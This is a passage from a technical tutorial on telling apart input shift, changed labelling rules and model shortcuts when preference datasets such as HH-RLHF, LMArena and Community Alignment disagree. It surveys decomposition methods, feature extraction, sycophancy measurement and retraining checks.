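Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether someone has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew the correct answer.

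| Experiment | Harder familiar cases | Changed rule | Rare or new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on people aged 25 or under, test on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Train on data with too many young people, test on everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Train in West Virginia, test in Maryland, leaving out education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

The terms also helped in choosing remedies. In the first experiment, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the second, the team already had examples of older people, and giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. For a preference model, the equivalent remedies are labelling new pairs of the missing kind and giving more weight to pairs in A that resemble those in B.

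### What a rule-shift term contains

The 9-point term in the invented example includes any difference in how divided the two sets of labels are. Suppose that a worker in A sides with the majority 80% of the time and a voter in B 75% of the time, both on shared inputs and elsewhere. The model's 29% error against A's labels then means that it picks the workers' majority choice on 85% of shared pairs. If it also picked the voters' majority choice on 85%, its error against B's labels would be 32.5%. So 3.5 of the 9 points come from B's more divided labels, and the other 5.5 from differences between the two majorities. This split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. Changing the majorities first attributes 6.6 points to them and 2.4 to the more divided labels.

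An error of 38% means the model picks the voters' majority choice on 74% of shared pairs. Because each pair has only two options, the two majorities must differ on at least 11% of shared pairs (85 − 74) and at most 41% (15 + 26). If these differences are unrelated to the model's errors, the majorities differ on about 16% of shared pairs.

Differing majorities still aren't evidence of different values. In the Maryland experiment, the rule-shift term was large because the researchers had left education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland have more education on average, so people with the same recorded details had different chances of having a job in the two states. Once the researchers added education, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

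Education was a hidden context, something that influences a label but is not among the model's inputs. Preference datasets have many of these. One set of annotators may have seen the earlier conversation, or read the responses with headings and tables displayed properly, or known enough medicine to notice an error. In the invented example, A's workers had an instruction about harmlessness and B's voters had none, which could account for all 5.5 points. The decomposition can't detect this, so the analyst needs a relabelling experiment.

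A small rule-shift term doesn't establish agreement either, because it measures the change in the model's error, not in the labels. On pairs where the model does no better than chance, B's voters could reverse all the workers' choices and the model's error would still be 50%. Reversals that raise the model's error on some pairs can also cancel out reversals that lower it on others. Repeating the analysis with a model trained on B is an easy safeguard, because that model will probably be weak on different pairs.

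The last term also needs care, because it compares two averages that both use B's labels, and A's workers by definition judged few pairs of the kind that distinguishes B. If the model does badly on those pairs, it may be mispredicting what A's workers would have chosen, or it may be predicting their choices correctly while B's voters prefer something else. Telling these explanations apart requires new labels from A's workers on B's pairs.

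### Too little overlap

The method fails when the classifier can tell the datasets apart perfectly, which is a real risk with public preference data. A classifier could probably separate SHP's Reddit comments from HH-RLHF's chatbot responses by style alone. Every weight would then be zero, so the weighted averages would be zero divided by zero.

Real classifiers rarely output exactly 0 or 1, so the software will still print three terms, but they will depend on a few unusual pairs. Cai and colleagues state that the decomposition is invalid if the datasets share no inputs, and their proof that the estimates are reliable assumes that the classifier's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An analyst should therefore check the spread of those probabilities before looking at the terms.

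Datasets written by language models can also differ in how similar the two responses in each pair are. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured this similarity using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). They found many more near-identical responses in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from the language model GPT-4. Two datasets with the same prompts could still share few inputs if annotators chose between similar answers in one and very different answers in the other.

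Partial overlap makes the estimates noisy. A common rough estimate of the effective number of pairs is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose 50 of B's 1,000 test pairs have a weight of 0.5 and the other 950 have a weight of 0.01. The effective number is then about 95, and the standard error on the 38% figure is about 5 points. If A's effective number is similar, the 9-point rule-shift term has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be due to chance. Reducing that standard error to 2 points would take about 1,100 effective pairs from each dataset. These figures don't account for the classifier's own errors, so Cai and colleagues recommend resampling the data many times and repeating the calculation each time.

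Giving the classifier less information, for example an embedding that captures the topic of a pair but not its style, can restore the overlap, but it can also make a shared rule look like two different rules. Suppose both groups always prefer the shorter answer, and the model always picks the more detailed one. The detailed answer is usually the shorter one in A and the longer one in B, so the model's picks usually match the labels in A but not in B. If the embedding omits length, pairs from A and B will look alike despite this difference, and the analysis will show a rule shift even though both groups follow the same rule.

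Cai and colleagues produced something close to this with satellite images. They compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained using DANN, a method that pushes the model towards internal features that look the same in old and new images. Both lost about 7 points of accuracy on the new images.

| Image classifier | Harder familiar cases | Changed rule | Rare or new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
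| Ordinary | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The images and their labels were the same for both. DANN had made the inputs look more alike, but its features no longer had a stable relationship with the labels, so most of the loss moved into the rule-shift term. Choosing an embedding for preference data involves the same trade-off, because a detailed embedding may leave no overlap between the datasets, while a crude one may make an unchanged labelling rule look as if it had changed. Running the decomposition with several embeddings will at least show whether the result depends on the embedding.

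Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the difference between two labelling rules can be undefined, not just hard to estimate from noisy data. A labelling rule is a conditional probability, and the data define it only for inputs that can occur. If B contains pairs that never occur in A, the average difference between the two rules over B's pairs can take any value, depending on how one assumes A's workers would have labelled them, and more data of the same kind won't help.

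They propose a replacement that is always defined. It uses entropic optimal transport to match inputs in one dataset to nearby inputs in the other. This technique minimises the total distance between matched inputs, subject to a penalty that spreads each match over several neighbours and guarantees a unique solution. The rule shift is the average difference between the label probabilities of matched inputs. If 70% of A's workers prefer the more cautious response in one pair, and 40% of B's voters do in the matched pair, that match contributes 0.3.

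This measure can be computed for any two datasets, but it doesn't isolate a change in the labelling rule when their inputs are very different. Suppose the same people labelled two datasets, one about cooking and the other about tax. The matched pairs would still have different label probabilities, so the measure would indicate a rule shift even though the rule was the same. It is informative when matches are close, so an analyst should report the typical distance between matches next to it. Chen and Xia tested it on enzymes and two sets of images, so its behaviour on preference pairs is unknown.

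### The overlap within HH-RLHF

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chatbot trained on one set of preferences loses them when trained on another. They used up to 9,000 training pairs each from the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, and looked for exact matches between the two. Only 0.86% of prompts appeared in both halves, and no pair had opposite labels in them. They conclude that the conflict between the halves comes mainly from different distributions rather than contradictory labels.

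The check is too weak to support that conclusion. An overlap of 0.86% among 9,000 prompts is about 77 prompts. A label can flip only if both responses match as well, and HH-RLHF's chatbots wrote new responses in each conversation, so a repeated prompt would usually come with different ones. Bhandari and colleagues don't report how many complete pairs matched. If all 77 did, finding no flips would suggest that the true flip rate is below about 4%. If five did, a rate as high as 45% would still be plausible. If none did, no label could have flipped, even if the two groups of workers disagreed about everything.

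The training results in the same study do show some kind of conflict. Bhandari and colleagues measured how often training raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the original chatbot. A figure of 50% means no effect. The figure was 38.1% for helpfulness pairs after training on harmlessness alone, and 41.1% for harmlessness pairs after training on helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues had also found below-chance scores in both directions, using separate preference models.

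A changed rule could produce these figures, but so could generalisation error. A chatbot trained on harmlessness pairs might learn to favour guarded replies even to questions about cooking, where the harmlessness workers themselves would have preferred a full recipe. Helpfulness and harmlessness don't always conflict. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for each, training on helpfulness alone raised the harmlessness figure to 73.5%.

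Exact string matching also misses near-duplicates, such as two people asking how to pick a lock in slightly different words. The classifier weights would pick up some of these. Having workers from each project label a few hundred of the other project's pairs would be a more decisive check.

### Locating the shift

If the rule-shift term is large, the analyst will want to know which pairs are responsible. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, point out that a small average change can conceal a severe one in a subgroup. To use their method, SHIFT, the analyst sets the smallest subgroup size and the smallest performance loss that would matter. The first stage tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than that amount, with separate tests for changed inputs and a changed rule. If so, the second stage tests whether a change involving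 only one or a few variables would account for the loss.

In the second stage, SHIFT flags a variable when the test fails to rule it out. With little data the test can rule out almost nothing, so a long list of flagged variables may mean only that the sample was small. Singh and colleagues have a human expert decide which flagged variables are real causes.

SGShift, first released in 2025, concentrates on the changed rule. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, note that Cai and colleagues measure a rule shift without explaining it. SGShift keeps the model trained on the first dataset fixed and learns a correction from the second, with a penalty that sets most of the correction's coefficients to zero. Applied to a preference model, it would look like this:

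log-odds that B's voters choose the first response = (score difference from the model trained on A) + δ₁ × (difference in length) + δ₂ × (difference in caution) + …

The features with non-zero coefficients are those that B's voters weigh differently from the model. If δ₁ were 0.5 per hundred words, the voters would choose a response 62% of the time over one that is a hundred words shorter but has the same model score and matches it in every other feature.

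A non-zero coefficient may also reflect a mistake in the model. If the model undervalues length even by the standards of A's workers, a correction for length will improve its predictions on B even if the labelling rule hasn't changed. Lyu and colleagues therefore offer a version that fits one correction for both datasets and another for B only, and treats only the B correction as a shift. This accounts for mistakes the model makes on both datasets, but not those it makes only on unfamiliar pairs.

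Both methods need their inputs to be named variables, such as a patient's age or diagnosis. A preference pair is just text, so someone must first choose the variables by hand or extract them with automatic tools such as sparse autoencoders.

### Transfer between datasets

Researchers have measured how well preference models trained on one dataset predict the labels in another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did so with three helpfulness datasets: the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, and HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. Their main interest was in models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but they also trained models with 8 billion parameters on the original labels. The accuracies for the Llama model were:

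| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpful) | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

Such a table is best read down the columns, because each column has one set of test pairs and therefore one agreement ceiling, so divided labels can't explain the differences within it. In the HelpSteer3 row, the model seems to lose 18 points when tested on HH-RLHF, but a model trained on HH-RLHF itself scores only 72.6% there, so the loss from using the wrong training data is about 12 points. The average loss was 5.2 points across all the combinations Le and colleagues tried, which included a second model and three harmlessness datasets, and about 8 points among the helpfulness datasets.

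These losses combine both kinds of shift. The preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (word fragments), compared with 56 in HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback's labels don't come from people. The datasets also differ greatly in size. Le and colleagues say that prompts, responses and labelling policies all vary together, so their experiments can't identify a single cause.

Comparing transfer in both directions can also help separate the two cases. Suppose two groups label the same kinds of pairs, their majorities differ on a share d of them, and each group's model has learned its own majority's choices perfectly. When tested on the other group's labels, each model will then achieve 1 − 2d times the above-chance accuracy of that group's own model, even if one group's labels are noisier. A pure rule shift should therefore reduce above-chance accuracy by the same proportion in both directions.

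*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) reports humour results that don't fit this pattern. A model trained on jokes rated by Reddit users scored 52% on a Scale AI dataset, against 64% for a model trained on that dataset, so it kept 2 of the 14 points above chance, or 14%. In the other direction, the Scale AI model scored 72% on the Reddit jokes, against 83% for the Reddit model, and kept 67% of the points above chance. The paper attributes the result to a mixture of general features of good jokes and the biases of particular communities. Biases alone would not make the transfer so lopsided, so at least part of the cause must be that the two datasets contain different jokes, or that one model learned its own group's taste less well or picked up more shortcuts. The imbalance between HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF is much milder, at 48% in one direction and 61% in the other.

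Extra training data of the wrong kind does little to improve transfer. Shen and colleagues tested models on RewardBench, a benchmark with separate categories for chat, reasoning and safety. Training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, and enlarging a dataset often brought no improvement and sometimes made results worse. This design can't separate unfamiliar inputs from a changed labelling rule either, because the benchmark has its own prompts and standard for a correct answer.

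Researchers can isolate an input shift by changing the text and keeping the labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, machine-translated pairs from three of SHP's Reddit forums into Korean, Thai and Chinese and kept the original labels. Models trained on the English versions averaged 62% on the translations, while models trained on the translations averaged 66%. The gap ranged from 0 to 9 points across forums and languages. In a second test, a language model rewrote the training data in formal English. Models trained on the rewritten text scored 67% on the original posts, compared with 73% for models trained on text like the posts.

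Input shift alone therefore lowered these models' scores by about 4 points in one test and 6 in the other, roughly as much as the average loss between the datasets that Le and colleagues compared. The comparison is loose because Wu and Choudhury used a smaller model, with 2 billion parameters. Even so, a loss of 5 points between two preference datasets is no reason to suspect that their annotators disagree. The translation test does not show whether Korean speakers share Reddit users' tastes, since no Korean speaker labelled anything.

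Wu and Choudhury then closed most of the gap without any new labels. Their method, DIAL, trains a preference model on labelled English pairs and unlabelled translations, and pushes its internal features to be similar for both, much as DANN does. Accuracy on the translations rose to 66%, matching models trained on labelled translations. DIAL worked where DANN had failed, probably because the translated pairs kept their original labels. The theory behind DIAL assumes that one preference function applies to both sets of text. Applied to the invented datasets, DIAL would make the voters' pairs look more like the workers' and then predict the workers' choices for both.

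## Finding which features of a response the datasets value differently

An analyst learns from a rule-shift term of 9 points that B's voters label some shared pairs differently from A's workers, but not whether the two groups disagree about jokes, refusals or bullet points. Movva and colleagues extract such features from the text automatically. In seven public datasets, they found several features that annotators reward in one dataset and penalise in another.

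### Extracting features from the text

Movva and colleagues first turn both responses into embeddings and subtract one from the other. This gives 1,536 numbers that together represent how the responses differ, though no single number has a clear meaning to a reader. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are nonzero for an average pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

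Next, the language model GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses Markdown-style formatting". A smaller language model uses the description to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. The correlation between these judgements and the autoencoder's values is the description's fidelity. The team discards features whose correlation could easily be due to chance, leaving about 20 of the 32 in an average dataset. Mean fidelity was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough labels, and the team recommends reading pairs with a range of values before relying on a description.

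The last step is a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen among pairs with the same difference in length. Without ℓ, β would include the effect of length for any feature that is common in long responses. The team also converts β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often A wins when A has the feature than when B has it. For refusing a request in LMArena, the change is −31 points, so a refusal wins roughly 35% of the time against a response of the same length that doesn't refuse.

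These features capture most of what a preference model can learn, but the share varies a lot between datasets. Predictions from the features scored 0.672 on average, and those from a fully trained preference model scored 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the features achieved 67% of the preference model's improvement over guessing, with a range from 93% in LMArena to 30% in HH-RLHF. They also achieved an average of 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings.

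The figure is probably low partly because the features describe only the responses, not the prompts. Refusing is a good answer to some HH-RLHF prompts and a bad answer to others, so its average effect isn't very informative. When Movva and colleagues let the effect of the embeddings depend on the prompt, prediction on HH-RLHF improved from 0.647 to 0.674, a bigger gain than in the average dataset. Any feature comparison involving HH-RLHF therefore leaves out much of what its workers responded to.

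The features also depend somewhat on technical choices. Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing them with other embeddings and got many near-duplicates. After they added their own training objective, they recovered two of the most important features in Community Alignment, sustainability and the use of lists. Movva and colleagues, however, found closely matching features in HH-RLHF after changing the embedding model or the random seed.

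None of this shows why annotators chose as they did. Movva and colleagues say they can tell that a feature goes with a preference, but can't be sure that it causes one. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing in a standard preference model favours either explanation. A developer still needs to know about features that merely accompany a preference, because a model can learn them just as easily.

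### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a dataset's pairs, and an expressed preference if it also predicts which response annotators choose. The autoencoder and the descriptions don't use the labels, so an analyst can list a dataset's measurable preferences before anyone labels it.

PRISM and Community Alignment share an instruction, but their measurable preferences barely overlap. The strongest feature in PRISM is whether a response gives an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. The two responses differ on this feature in 23% of pairs, and the informative one gains 44 points. PRISM's annotators also liked neutral discussion of religion (+9) and disliked definitive opinions (−8), but they disliked refusals to give any opinion on a controversial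 topic even more (−14).

The 31 features in Community Alignment include optimism, luxury, respect for tradition and spiritual reflection. None is about refusals, so the dataset can't show how its annotators feel about them.

Annotators can also show little preference about a feature even when it differs in enough pairs to measure its effect. In 12% of Community Alignment pairs, one response makes its answer depend on the user's circumstances while the other gives a definite recommendation. This difference changes the win rate by only 1 point, so annotators showed almost no preference on average. Two groups with opposite preferences could still produce that average.

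### Features with opposite effects

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so their features don't match. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose twelve features general enough to occur in several of them. A language model judged which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, and the team ran the same regression on these judgements. They left out any feature that occurred in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

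Some features had the same effect everywhere. Annotators generally preferred direct, on-topic answers, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. Others reversed:

| Feature | Preferred in | Disfavoured in |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of advice | SHP, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal tone, with jokes or emojis | SHP, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | SHP | Community Alignment |

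In PRISM, informal tone had the largest effect of the twelve features. Across all twelve, the datasets tended to split into two groups, with SHP and LMArena in one and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment in the other. The first group records the votes of people who came to a website for their own purposes, while the second records the choices of paid annotators. The split could reflect differences between the people or the effect of being paid to judge.

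The datasets seem to differ even more sharply on refusals. In LMArena, a response loses 31 points for refusing the user's request, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, a response loses 14 points for engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing. But these figures come from each dataset's own features, not from the shared test. The features also aren't exact opposites, because the LMArena one covers refusals of any kind and the HH-RLHF one covers only violent or illegal requests.

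HH-RLHF's workers also disliked evasion in general. Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points there too. Both groups therefore prefer direct answers to evasive ones, and they disagree mainly about harmful requests. On those, LMArena's voters appear to want the content itself. Responses that avoided sexual descriptions lost 14 points, and the effect remained after the team removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

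The HH-RLHF figure may not describe what the dataset's workers would want for themselves. In the red-teaming half, they identified the more harmful reply, and the dataset records the other one as preferred. Someone can recognise a reply as harmful and still choose it when using a chatbot privately.

The reversal on jokes has a different weakness. SHP's jokes came from Reddit users and HH-RLHF's from Anthropic's early chatbots, so two groups with the same sense of humour could have liked the first and disliked the second because the first were funnier. The comparison can't rule this out, because the judge recorded only which response contained more of a joke, and the pairs were random samples from each dataset, not shared inputs. Running the regression with the classifier's overlap weights makes each coefficient describe similar pairs, but this reduces the problem only if the classifier's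 inputs distinguish good jokes from bad ones.

### Principles instead of features

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to generate explanations for preference judgements. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model judges responses by it. The inverse problem is to start from the judgements and find a short list of principles that would reproduce as many of them as possible.

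Their algorithm shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the algorithm drops any that don't help reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by how many more labels they get right than wrong.

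In one test, the team reversed all the labels in a public dataset, so that the annotators appeared to prefer the worse response. GPT-4o derived principles from 65 of these pairs. When it used them to judge new pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels, compared with 27% when it was only asked for the better response. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. A list of principles may therefore describe a dataset well but fail to reproduce its labels because the judging model cannot follow it.

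Different lists of principles can reproduce the same labels equally well, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge, so two datasets with different lists don't necessarily disagree. It would be more informative to apply the principles derived from dataset A to dataset B and look for any that are usually right in A and usually wrong in B.

Movva and colleagues, who designed the autoencoder method, compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's ten strongest features per dataset. Of the 50 autoencoder features, 43 predicted the labels after controlling for length and for each other, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not capture the preference for unsafe responses in LMArena or the aversion to sustainability in Community Alignment. They did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, when the regression included both sets. The principles tend to be broad, such as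 answering with specifics, whereas the autoencoder finds narrower features that are more useful for locating a contradiction.

### Agreement with the user

An analyst who suspects that the datasets value a particular feature differently can measure that feature directly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance, so agreeing with a true claim doesn't count.

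They used a language model to find the claims in a user's messages, judge whether each was valid, and rate each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 test responses, the grader's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. All 24 errors were false alarms. They then graded 41,783 conversations from three preference datasets. The gap in the table below is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

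| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF and LMArena show the same expressed preference for agreeable responses. When two responses differed in agreeableness, people in both datasets chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Their gaps differ only because a smaller share of LMArena's pairs differed in this way. Community Alignment had the smallest share of such pairs, but its annotators also seem to have cared less about agreeableness. If its share had matched HH-RLHF's, its gap would still be only about 3 points.

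The datasets diverge more in particular kinds of conversation. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was +23.4 points in LMArena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The order changed for invalid claims from users who seemed open to correction, where the gap was −3.5 in LMArena, +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment. These results therefore don't show that LMArena's voters generally want flattery and Community Alignment's annotators don't. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a preference either way.

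Preferred responses were also only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.0 points in LMArena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on the mixture of claims, users and annotation instructions. This explains their results better than a general difference between populations in how much people like being told they are right.

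### A penalty for sustainability

In Community Alignment, a response loses 34 points for emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. Another wanted help building a first website and received advice about web hosts that use renewable energy. The responses probably included environmental advice because they were generated with a prompt that called for "diverse values".

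Other features in the dataset support this explanation. Responses gained 20 points for not emphasising community, 19 for not emphasising technology and 14 for avoiding an economic framing, and they lost 25 for offering spiritual reflections instead of practical details. It is hard to think of an ideology that opposes all four, but annotators who just wanted an answer to their question would produce this pattern. They would also favour direct, practical suggestions, which gained 36 points, the second-largest effect in the dataset.

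A preference model trained on these labels may make the generalisation error of giving lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, including answers about home insulation, where the same annotators might welcome it. If an analyst then tested the model on a dataset full of environmental questions, its predictions would differ from many of the labels, and the two groups of annotators would seem to disagree about the environment.

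Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they chose a response, so an analyst could read the explanations for the pairs that mention sustainability. In a sample of 5,000 explanations classified by a language model, 60% mentioned at least one of the features active in the pair being explained, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But people aren't always good at explaining their choices, and many of these explanations are short.

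Wojtowicz and colleagues ask for reasons in a more structured way. After each choice, their system shows people what the model would infer about their preferences and lets them confirm, remove or change each inference. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these corrections could improve predictions of the participants' other choices. An annotator who rejected the second-hand outfit could use this system to remove the inference that they dislike sustainability.

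### Shortcuts in the preference model

Verhoeven and colleagues approach the same problem from the model's side, by finding out which pairs it can predict from general rules and which it has to learn individually. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is defined for each pair as

memorisation = (probability of the annotator's choice when the pair is in the training data) − (the same probability when it is not)

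Suppose models give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9 if they trained on the pair and 0.3 if they didn't. The memorisation is the difference, 0.6. In this case, the models' general rules favour the response the annotator rejected, and training on the pair taught them an exception. If both probabilities are 0.9, the general rules already predict the annotator's choice.

To estimate both probabilities, Verhoeven and colleagues included each pair in 20 of their 25 training subsets and left it out of the other five, always keeping each person's pairs together. They then trained a separate model to predict the results from 84 automatically annotated features of each response and from information about the conversation, the annotator and the chatbot.

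In PRISM, where the chatbot that wrote each response mattered most, the preference models ranked the 21 chatbots in nearly the same order as the participants did. The models also overgeneralised the preference for length and compliance. On unseen pairs, they tended to favour the longer, more complex response and the one that did what the user asked, so they had to memorise the cases in which someone preferred a short answer or a refusal. In Community Alignment, the models also learned traces of how the annotators had been recruited.

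These shortcuts could account for some of the reversals. PRISM's annotators appear to dislike an informal tone, but the chatbots that wrote informally may also have been the weaker ones. Movva and colleagues' regression controls for length but not for which chatbot wrote the response. This is easy to check in PRISM, because both responses come from the same chatbot after the first turn of a conversation. If informal responses still lose in those later turns, differences between chatbots can't be the reason.

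The experiment probably exaggerates how much an ordinary preference model memorises. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one and then fell from 65% to 63% in PRISM and from 72% to 69% in Community Alignment. Five held-out runs per pair also give noisy estimates, and the team describes its findings as associations, not causes. Repeating the experiment on PRISM with a model three times as large gave much the same pattern.

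### Editing one feature

The most direct way to find out whether a feature matters is to change only that feature. Suppose the regression in the invented example shows that jokes help a response in dataset B and hurt it in dataset A. An analyst can take a few hundred prompts of a kind common in both datasets and prepare two versions of one response to each, with the same facts and about the same length, but with a joke in only one. Workers from A and voters from B then choose between the versions under their original instructions, and the model trained on A scores both.

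| A's workers prefer | B's voters prefer | A's model scores higher | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | Joking version | Plain version | The groups' labelling rules differ on jokes |
| Plain version | Plain version | Plain version | The voters rewarded something that accompanied jokes in B |
| Neither | Neither | Plain version | The model learned a shortcut |

With 400 choices per group, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 60/40 preference from an even split. Scoring the edited pairs with the model alone is a sensible first step because it takes very little compute. If the scores hardly change, jokes aren't the reason the model contradicts B's labels. If they change a lot, the analyst still needs people's choices to check whether the model is right about the jokes.

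Changing only one feature of a response is difficult. Removing a joke also shortens the response, and a language model that rewrites text leaves traces of its own style. If the same model rewrites the versions with and without the joke, both will contain those traces. Someone should also read a sample of the edits to check that the facts haven't changed.

The analyst can test the competing explanations on prompts for which they predict different results. For sustainability, half of the prompts could be about clothes or websites and the other half about insulation or electric cars. If Community Alignment's annotators dislike irrelevant advice, they will reject the environmental version in the first half and accept it in the second. In that case, a model that marks it down in both halves has learned a shortcut. If the annotators also reject it in both halves, the model has predicted their choices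 correctly and the disagreement may be about values.

### Retraining with other seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Preference models that differ only in their seed are usually almost equally accurate on pairs like their training data, so if they disagree on other pairs, the training data did not determine which response to prefer.

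Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that preference models with similar accuracy on familiar text could give very different scores to the text that a chatbot produced while training against one of them. Averaging the scores of several models helped, and it helped more if the models also differed in their pretraining, the stage at which a language model first learns from large amounts of text. But even these averages could be wrong, because the models shared some errors.

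In the invented example, an analyst could train ten versions of A's model and compare the probabilities they give to a joking response from B. If these range from 0.2 to 0.8, the workers' labels don't determine an answer, and the original model's prediction isn't evidence that the workers would have disagreed with the voters. To find out whether they would, the analyst can have A's workers label some pairs of this kind.

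If all ten probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.3, the workers may really dislike jokes, or every version may have learned the same shortcut. The results from Verhoeven and colleagues show that the second explanation is realistic. The shortcuts they describe are averages over many training runs, so the runs must have tended to make the same mistakes, and the larger model made similar ones. Widely scattered probabilities are therefore good evidence of generalisation error, but close agreement doesn't rule it out. Using base models from different developers makes the test stricter than changing the seed alone.

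### Training a second model on B

To learn what B's voters have in common, the analyst trains a second model on B, because the first model covers only A's workers. The analyst then compares the two models' choices on pairs similar to ones in both datasets.

The models will disagree on some of these pairs even if the two groups don't, because neither model is perfect. In the invented example, A's model picks the workers' majority choice on 85% of shared pairs. If B's model does equally well for the voters and the two models' errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 25% of pairs even when the majorities are identical. A more reliable baseline is how often two models disagree when they are trained on separate samples of A, each as large as B's training set.

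Suppose this baseline is 25%, and A's and B's models disagree on 33% of shared pairs. The extra 8 points come from the difference between the datasets, and the analyst can break them down by feature. If the models disagree on 65% of pairs in which only one response contains a joke, and on 25% of all other pairs, jokes account for the whole excess. Such pairs would have to make up a fifth of the shared inputs (0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 25 = 33). The two majorities would prefer different responses in about 80% of them, or 16% of all shared pairs, which matches the estimate from the rule-shift term.

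If the two models disagree no more often than the baseline on shared inputs, and diverge only on pairs that are rare in one of the datasets, unfamiliar inputs are a more likely explanation than a difference in values. This result is weaker evidence when both models started from the same base model, because a shared bias, such as one towards long responses, could make them agree on pairs on which the two groups disagree.

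Each model may also have learned a shortcut. If most of the jokes in A came from a weak chatbot, the model trained on A might penalise jokes that the workers would have enjoyed. The analyst should therefore check that the workers' labels reverse between the datasets as well as the models' scores, and that A's workers reject the joke when it is the only difference between two responses. Even then, they may have been following their instruction about harmlessness rather than their own taste.

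## Separating the effect of instructions from the effect of people

An analyst can't tell from dataset A whether its workers reject jokes out of taste or because of their instruction, since every worker received the same one. The analyst needs labels from the same workers under a different instruction.

### Why people and instructions change together

The builders of a preference dataset usually recruit one group of annotators and give them one set of instructions. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's annotators to rely solely on their own opinions, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators applied Nvidia's definitions. If the two datasets disagree about some kind of response, the cause could be the people or the instructions, and neither dataset shows how its annotators would have judged under the other's instructions.

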